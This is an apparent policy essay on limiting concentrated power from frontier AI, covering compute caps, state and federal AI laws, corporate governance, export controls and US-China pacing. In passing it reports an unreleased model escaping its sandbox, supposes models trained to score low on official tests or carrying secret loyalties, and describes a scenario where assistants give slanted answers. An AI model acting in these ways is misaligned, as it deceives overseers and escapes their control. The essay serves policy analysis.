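A chief executive with exclusive use of a large data centre could run thousands of AI workers on a private project. Amodei has suggested a pledge that no individual should use large amounts of compute unaccountably, which would address this risk. To apply it, a company would meter each project's compute use and, above some limit, require a written purpose and approval from a second person with independent authority.

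The limit on how much computing power a senior employee can use without approval should be an absolute amount, because a percentage allows more use as a company grows. If the limit were 1 per cent, a senior employee at a company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could use 10,000 of them without approval. The November 2026 export rule applies when a data centre offers Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s. No American law sets a similar limit on how many chips one American executive may direct. A leader could still get around such a limit by dividing a project among several employees or describing it as ordinary research.

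Sharing strong capabilities with several trusted parties prevents exclusive access. If a legislature's advisers, a rival laboratory and an independent auditor can all use a model as strong as the chief executive's, they have a better chance of noticing and defending against a plan. They need access soon after the company's own staff get it, and enough computing power to make serious use of the model.

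Each additional user of a model is another opportunity for theft or misuse. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting partners send requests, but they can then cut the partners off. Companies can also decide who gets access. Anthropic picked the first organisations in Project Glasswing itself, so the programme spread the defensive benefits of a strong model without giving anyone a right to use it.

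### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

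California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

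SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

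The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

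An executive who gained hidden influence over a government department would probably not cause any of these incidents. Even an executive who ordered a model to carry out a cyberattack might fall outside the definition, because a human would be supervising the model. The reports on internal use could still reveal a dangerous private lead, but the law does not require a company to look for misuse by its own leaders.

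The whistleblower section comes closer. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must show the reports every quarter to officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report. An engineer in another department may not qualify for protection, however, and the narrow definition of catastrophic risk applies here too. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report illegal acts, but using unreleased models to gain political influence may not be illegal.

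New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315, which followed in 2026, covers the same three subjects.

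Neither California nor New York gives officials a general power to block a dangerous model. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, now argues that Congress should go beyond transparency to binding tests. The details of how officials carry out a transparency law can also greatly weaken it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One such choice is how much detail officials demand in the quarterly summaries.

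### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists these six companies as signatories, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which run much of the computing power that developers rent.

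*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

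At a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies each agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

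The accord covers models in training as well as those on sale, so an auditor could examine a model before anyone outside the company used it. Reporting directly to independent directors is also a sensible check on a chief executive. But the listed risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor could therefore approve every control without checking whether the model was secretly loyal to the person who ordered the audit.

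Enforcement depends on reputation and on the companies' wish to please the White House. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

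### Four proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace these promises with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

That last point is a change from the original FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed it in July 2026 to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have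 published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose only Republican backer is Maloy.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
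| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company, who would test models before internal or external use |
| Pace of capability growth | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator could require limits on capability growth or on the resources that go into it |

The MONITOR Act has the strictest approval rule, which would give the administration's informal licensing of models a legal basis. Companies would know that they needed permission and could cite a statute if officials favoured a rival. But the rule requires approval only at release, so companies could still use unreleased models internally without it.

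The SAFE AI Act would close much of that gap by requiring tests before internal deployment. Evaluators working on site would also see things a company might leave out of a report, such as an unexplained training run or a project only the chief executive could access. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had called a related idea, independent monitors inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions.

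An administration that wanted exclusive access to strong AI could start by using government evaluators. They would know each company's best capabilities before its rivals, the courts or Congress did, and they would report to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", but much depends on what the final text provides. Evaluators would be harder for one official to use if they also reported to Congress or worked in teams from several bodies.

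Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses AI systems that build better AI systems. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would prevent a developer from gaining a runaway lead through automated research, and people who could object would remain in the laboratory.

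Setting a sensible limit would be difficult. Tadepalli's model has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI made a company's researchers ten times as productive, a regulator who wanted to keep progress at its old pace would have to cut research compute by a factor of 10^(0.55/0.45), or about 17. If the regulator only froze research compute, progress would run at about three and a half times the old pace. The formula may not hold for changes this large, but it suggests that modest limits on chips would achieve little.

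A limit on capability growth itself avoids this calculation but needs a good measure of capability, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely depending on the method. A company near the limit would dispute whichever measure the regulator chose, and it could train a model to score low on the official tests.

Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, most measures would apply from the second half of 2028. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it would not cover a leader who deliberately used a model to gain power, because those actions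 would be intended.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, is the strongest proposed domestic limit. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N* that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, and argued that it would criminalise today's AI.

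A ban would apply to a chief executive as much as to anyone else, because it forbids the capability whatever the user's intentions. It would therefore prevent exclusive access to superhuman models and any lead built on them, but not the wealth and influence that companies gain from models below the limit. A broad definition of the banned capability would block useful products, while a narrow one would let developers build models that fall just short of it. Officials would need enough access to data centres to detect a secret training run. Many critics add that a ban would let China take the lead.

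### Who can overrule the people in charge

Corporate governance determines who can block a chief executive's decisions without waiting for the government to act. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Both mainly want the company to do well, so they may welcome a private lead. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and a company can give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024.

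The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, choose their own successors and have the right to elect a majority of the directors, so they could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not say how large when it described the arrangement in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further, because he worries that neither companies nor governments can safely be "fully entrusted" with such capable AI.

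A non-profit foundation owns only a minority of the shares in OpenAI's operating company, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for letting the company restructure in October 2025. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to halt a release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of major changes in governance.

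These conditions differ from a pledge because state officials can go to court over them. They work best against an open breach, such as a decision to abolish the committee, and give the attorneys general much less help in detecting a secret project. The same people fill most of the seats on both boards, so the foundation would often be supervising its own members.

Formal powers can also fail in a crisis. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it had the right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. The employees were a stronger check than the directors, but on that occasion they supported Altman, and they had a financial interest in the company's success. A company that had automated most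 of its research would not face such a threat.

Founders whose shares carry extra votes are the hardest to overrule from inside their companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, though he owns a far smaller share of its stock, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for will therefore be far less independent in practice at Meta than at a company without a controlling shareholder. Elon Musk has long held a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, but neither is its chief executive.

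| Arrangement | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect a majority of the directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| OpenAI's foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors | No one inside the company, though the attorneys general can enforce their conditions in court |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt the release of a model | The foundation's board, within the attorneys general's conditions |
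| Founder voting control | Choose the directors and, through them, the managers | Courts and legislatures, but not other shareholders |
| Board committee under the White House Accord | Review audits and demand repairs | The full board, and any shareholder who controls it |
| Voluntary pledge | Commit the company publicly | The company's own leaders |

Voluntary pledges are the easiest rules to undo. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that pausing would achieve little if competitors carried on. That may be true, but the promise lasted only as long as the company agreed with it. SB 53 strengthens such pledges slightly by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and, if they make a material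 change, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The most useful combination for restraining a leader would be a governance body with the power to act and an auditor who reports directly to it. Anthropic's Trust could dismiss directors who hid a secret loyalty, but only if someone told the trustees. A government evaluator embedded in a company might discover a private project but have no power to act on it under a statute that covers only weapons and cyberattacks.

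### Whether safety rules entrench large companies

Large companies can use safety rules to keep out competitors. Schiff writes that he is glad the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", but a critic would take their enthusiasm as a reason for concern. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a safety framework or a set of tests costs roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earned $50 billion.

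Legislators have responded by setting thresholds. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and its computing threshold already excludes most start-ups. If a developer rented H100s at $2 an hour and got 40 per cent of their theoretical speed on sixteen-bit operations, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Newer chips are cheaper to use, but a company that can pay for such a training run can also afford to write a safety framework. The original FRONTIER Act also varied its duties with the size of the developer, and Ripon Advance quotes Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

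These rules therefore burden the leading companies more than their smallest rivals, contrary to the charge that safety rules protect the leaders. The charge also fits poorly with the fact that OpenAI's president helps to fund a political group that opposes strict regulation. Company leaders would have less reason to fund such opposition if they expected the rules to protect their companies.

Revenue thresholds can also miss companies with powerful models, because a company that sells nothing may have very little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product and said it would not release one until it had built superintelligence. A developer following that plan could train a model above SB 53's computing threshold and still avoid the law's framework requirement and quarterly reports on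 internal use. Legislators could close this gap by also counting a company's spending on compute.

There is little direct evidence on what compliance costs. The best-known developers had already published safety frameworks before California required them, so that rule probably adds little cost for them. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, Amodei writes that if a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. This is an interested party's impression, and he gives no accounts to support it, but it is still a reason to let regulators revise their tests often.

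The charge is stronger against prior approval than against transparency. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits for permission, but a newcomer with one model earns nothing until it is approved. Approval could also shut out open-weight models, which limit what the leading developers can charge, if officials insisted on being able to withdraw a model after release. A firm deadline for each decision and public funding for the tests would both reduce the harm to newcomers.

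## How controls abroad and limits at home affect each other

A country that slows its own AI developers gives up some of its lead over other countries, so the length of that lead affects which domestic rules it can adopt without falling behind. A longer lead also reduces the foreign competition that the country's strongest company faces.

### A national lead as a budget for delay

Amodei supports both export controls and slower AI development, and thinks the controls help make the slowdown possible. In his September 2026 essay, he argued for "pacing", which means holding AI progress to a rate that safety work can match. He thinks this could give developers more time without the United States losing its lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it, including three pending chip bills, and enough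 of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

On this argument, a country can use its lead over a rival to slow down at home. Suppose the country is *L* months ahead and delays its own progress by *D* months. If the rival carries on as before, the remaining lead is *L* − *D*, so the country can delay by at most *L* months without falling behind. It can delay longer if the rival slows down too. If the rival loses a share *s* of the time that the leader gives up, the remaining lead is *L* − *D*(1 − *s*), and the longest possible delay is *L* ÷ (1 − *s*). With a nine-month lead, the leader could delay by nine months if the rival lost no time, and by 18 months if the rival lost half as much time as the leader.

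A slowdown in American AI development would probably slow China somewhat too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American algorithms to steal. Measures against distillation and theft lengthen the American lead, but they also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

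Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and he hopes that pacing will add a year or two before models reach critical capabilities. If China did not slow down at all, a one-year American delay would use up a 12-month lead. A six-month lead would cover a two-year delay only if China were also delayed by 18 months.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks even two years would be too short. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

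### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that 1,386 of them have signed. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

OpenAI then paused some of its work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The dates differ, so it is unclear whether OpenAI paused once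 or twice.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

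Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | None given |
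| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period gains more because it slows every round of AI improving AI. However, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

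Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. His estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

On these figures, the United States can easily keep its lead under Anthropic's measures. Three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would use up to five months, which is less than a six-month lead but more than a three-month one. None of the measures would gain anywhere near the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI can improve itself.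 At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

A company that pauses alone can pause for much less time, because it gives up part of its lead over other American companies. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause could erase half of a three-month lead. A law that slowed all American developers equally would preserve their order and reduce only their lead over China, which is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary pauses.

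It is also a reason to look at who is asking for the law. A slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order benefits the leader most, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing voluntarily. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Evaluators inside the company could check both claims. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people has a similar weakness. Constantin reports that it doesn't say who would check that companies complied.

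### The argument that limits at home help China

Opponents of domestic limits argue that a restricted American company will lose to a Chinese one. Facebook used this argument before the current AI boom. In April 2018 a press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which advised him to say, if asked about breaking up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Leavy (2026) makes a similar argument against pacing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

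Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) replies by comparing how much safety rules and chip sales would each reduce the American advantage in computing power. It estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years. The transparency laws and tests then under discussion would raise the cost of training a model by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Large chip sales to China could reduce it to about two times, according to a projection the essay cites.

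These ratios can be converted into time by assuming that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years and that each doubling is worth the same amount of time. On those assumptions, the safety rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days, and the chip sales would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. The conversion is rough, and the limits in the January 2026 rule make sales on that scale unlikely. Even so, people who oppose safety tests because of competition with China have little reason to support selling it chips. Astral Codex Ten names David Sacks as someone who held both positions.

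The reply works well for rules that cost little, but not for a pause of several months, which could use up much of the lead, or for rules that stop businesses from adopting AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is strongest in using AI in factories, robots and weapons, and that laws such as Colorado's, which would require assessments from any institution that uses AI for important decisions, are therefore a greater concern than tests for a few large developers.

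Competition law needs a separate answer because it mainly affects who does the research and how much computing power each company has. In 2018 the law professor Tim Wu replied to Facebook's argument by citing Japan. In the 1970s and 1980s Americans feared that Japanese companies would overtake theirs, but the government still sued IBM and broke up AT&T. Wu credits those cases with making room for new American software and internet companies. The AI Now Institute has similarly objected that large technology companies present their size as a national asset to avoid regulation.

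A break-up could still shorten the lead if it divided the computing power behind the country's best model. AI Futures Project argues that the computing power in a single project is what counts, and estimated that Google had only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute. By the conversion above, halving the leading project's computing power would shorten the lead by about four to seven months. Blocking an exclusive cloud contract, or stopping a leader from buying its closest competitor, would not have this effect. The race argument is therefore a reason for some caution about breaking up a frontier developer, but it has very little weight against ordinary merger control.

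China also regulates its own companies. In 2021 its competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Under rules from 2023, companies must register generative AI services with the authorities. An article in Lawfare calls registration a condition of survival for these companies and argues that tighter American export controls strengthen the system.

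This disproves the claim that China leaves its companies alone, but China is a poor model for limiting corporate power. The registration system controls what AI systems may say and how they make decisions, which increases the party's power over information. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in China, so they may not cover a developer's private use of a strong model.

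### A lead between countries and a lead between companies

Successful export controls weaken Chinese developers as competitors to the leading American company. How much this matters depends on how close the other American companies are. If the leader is three months ahead of the next American company and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, its closest competitor is American.

| Situation | Months ahead of the next American company | Months ahead of the best Chinese company | Months ahead of the nearest rival |
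|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting position | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Export controls put China six months further behind | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| The leader pulls away from its American rivals | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Both changes together | 18 | 15 | 15 |

Export controls don't change the top American AI company's lead over its nearest rival while another American company is close behind. Once the leader has pulled away from its American competitors, its nearest rival is foreign, and the controls extend its lead from nine months to 15. Customers, governments and auditors then have more trouble finding a comparable model that could expose a bias or secret loyalty in the leader's. A successful export policy therefore makes it more important to stop leading American companies from merging and to have the government buy AI from more than one of them.

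A Chinese rival is a limited check on an American company. The US government would not ask a Chinese developer to audit a model that US officials use. Chinese open-weight models are a better check, because anyone can run them and compare their answers with those of American models.

A short national lead can also be dangerous because it may push the government to centralize AI development. In 80,000 Hours' scenario about Apex AI, Chinese companies are only months behind, so the US government merges all American AI development into a secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats. People who ask their AI assistants about Apex's later merger hear that it serves the national interest.

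In that story, fear of losing removes the competition that had limited Apex. A longer lead would have made the emergency less convincing. The evidence for both dangers is hypothetical, so it doesn't show whether a longer lead makes corporate power more dangerous overall. But it suggests that the government's response to a threat from China matters as much as the length of the lead.

### When limits on companies strengthen the government

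A rule that takes power from a company often gives some of it to the officials who enforce the rule. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans to prevent power concentration could backfire, so it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

Proposals for a single national AI project are the clearest case. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans' general abilities. Combining companies' chips could speed up the work, since the same computing power achieves more in a single project. It would also end competition between the companies and put one chain of command in charge of the strongest models. A president who controlled that chain would have exclusive access to those models, which Forethought identifies as a risk factor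 for a coup.

Blocking powers carry a milder version of this risk. Amodei now wants a government agency to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Parekh observes that this comes close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could act even without an imminent danger. Lifland thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather the government decide than leave companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

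Fixed rules leave officials less room for favouritism. One option from the AI Futures Project would require every frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving no more than 5 per cent for private work on making models more capable. An administration could not easily use these uniform percentages to punish a company it disliked.

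The percentages would also limit a company's private power directly, because an executive could not devote most of a data centre to a secret project. Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would then probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, reversing the lead companies have now.

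Fixed rules have a drawback. The AI Futures Project calculates that limiting research to a constant share of computing power gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is worth less. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. That approach is more precise, but officials or evaluators have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and an administration could pressure them.

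Dividing the work among several institutions would reduce this danger. Congress could set the thresholds in law, several independent auditors could assess each model, an agency could issue the order, and a court could review it within a fixed time. The AI Futures Project proposes combining the auditors' estimates using the same weights for every company, so officials could not choose the auditor harshest on a particular developer. One of the think tank IFP's criteria for policy on automated AI research is avoiding a regulatory system that is "likely to be misused."

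The government's use of AI needs limits too. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He also proposes that anyone facing government action have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

Such a division would achieve little if every institution relied on the same supplier, as the council does in the Apex scenario. If an agency, a court and a legislature all used one developer's model to assess that developer, they could reach the same wrong conclusion and believe they had reached it independently.

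### Countries where the AI companies are foreign

Outside the United States and China, a government that wants to limit the leading AI companies usually has to regulate foreign ones. A tax or competition rule in Canada or France would apply to American companies, and the US government might treat it as a trade barrier. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

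In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The United States could therefore use export controls to punish other countries for their domestic measures. A government that depends on Nvidia's chips has to consider this risk before it taxes American AI companies or orders one of them to open its services to competitors.

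The United States has also shown that it can restrict foreign access to compute and AI models. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, describes the January 2025 caps on chip exports, which the United States later abandoned, as a clear signal that the country is "willing and able" to control access to compute. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that foreign customers can also lose access to a model overnight.

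Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would offer its members a more secure supply of chips. He wants joining to become steadily more attractive and staying out less attractive. He also says that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. That promise would mean more if the coalition's rules prevented the United States from withholding chips when an ally imposes a tax or brings a competition case.

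Some allies have leverage of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC and South Korea to the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, so the United States needs their cooperation for its own supply of chips. The European Union can also set conditions for selling to its large market, but its rules mostly apply to models that companies offer in Europe. They cannot stop an American developer from keeping its strongest model for private use in the United States.

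Chinese open-weight models give other countries an alternative to American suppliers, and therefore some bargaining power. American controls that slow the development of these models would reduce that power, even if the controls don't name those countries. The AI Futures Project addresses dependence on American suppliers in its *AI 2040* plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

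### What agreement between the United States and China could change

If China agreed to slow down as much as the United States did, an American delay would no longer reduce the American lead. In the budget formula, *s* would equal 1, and the lead would not limit how long the delay could last. Opponents of domestic limits could no longer argue that every month of caution helped China catch up, and governments would have less reason to merge their AI companies into a national project.

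The US and China have taken only small steps toward cooperation on AI so far. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this agreement as a starting point for broader cooperation. AI was also on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had named the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control as risks for the leaders to address.

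After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. IFP recommends using US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

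Verification would be difficult. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power more easily than they can tell what its models are doing. Satellite estimates can be imprecise, and the high end of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was almost four times the low end. On-site inspectors and chips that report their location would narrow that range, but secret work on better algorithms would still be hard to detect.

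China would also have to want the agreement. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would stay the same. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a deal would also face suspicion. When the Townhall columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

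The United States could offer to relax export controls as part of a deal with China to limit AI development, but that would conflict with using them to protect the American lead. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls in place. If they stay in place whatever China does, China gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. If the United States relaxes them and the deal later collapses, China keeps the chips. Releasing chips in stages, to data centres that inspectors can visit, would reduce that risk.

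Lifland would begin with an American pause to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. The time spent negotiating would reduce the American lead, so with a lead of six to twelve months, the United States could not wait long for an answer.

An agreement would not necessarily weaken the companies. Neither of the risks Bessent named concerns a company's power over its own country. A verified limit on how fast capabilities grow would make it harder for any company to gain a runaway lead, and inspectors might discover a secret training run that domestic regulators had missed. But the two governments would have a reason to keep the number of frontier developers small, because fewer companies are easier to monitor. A treaty that licensed only the existing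 developers would protect them from new competitors.
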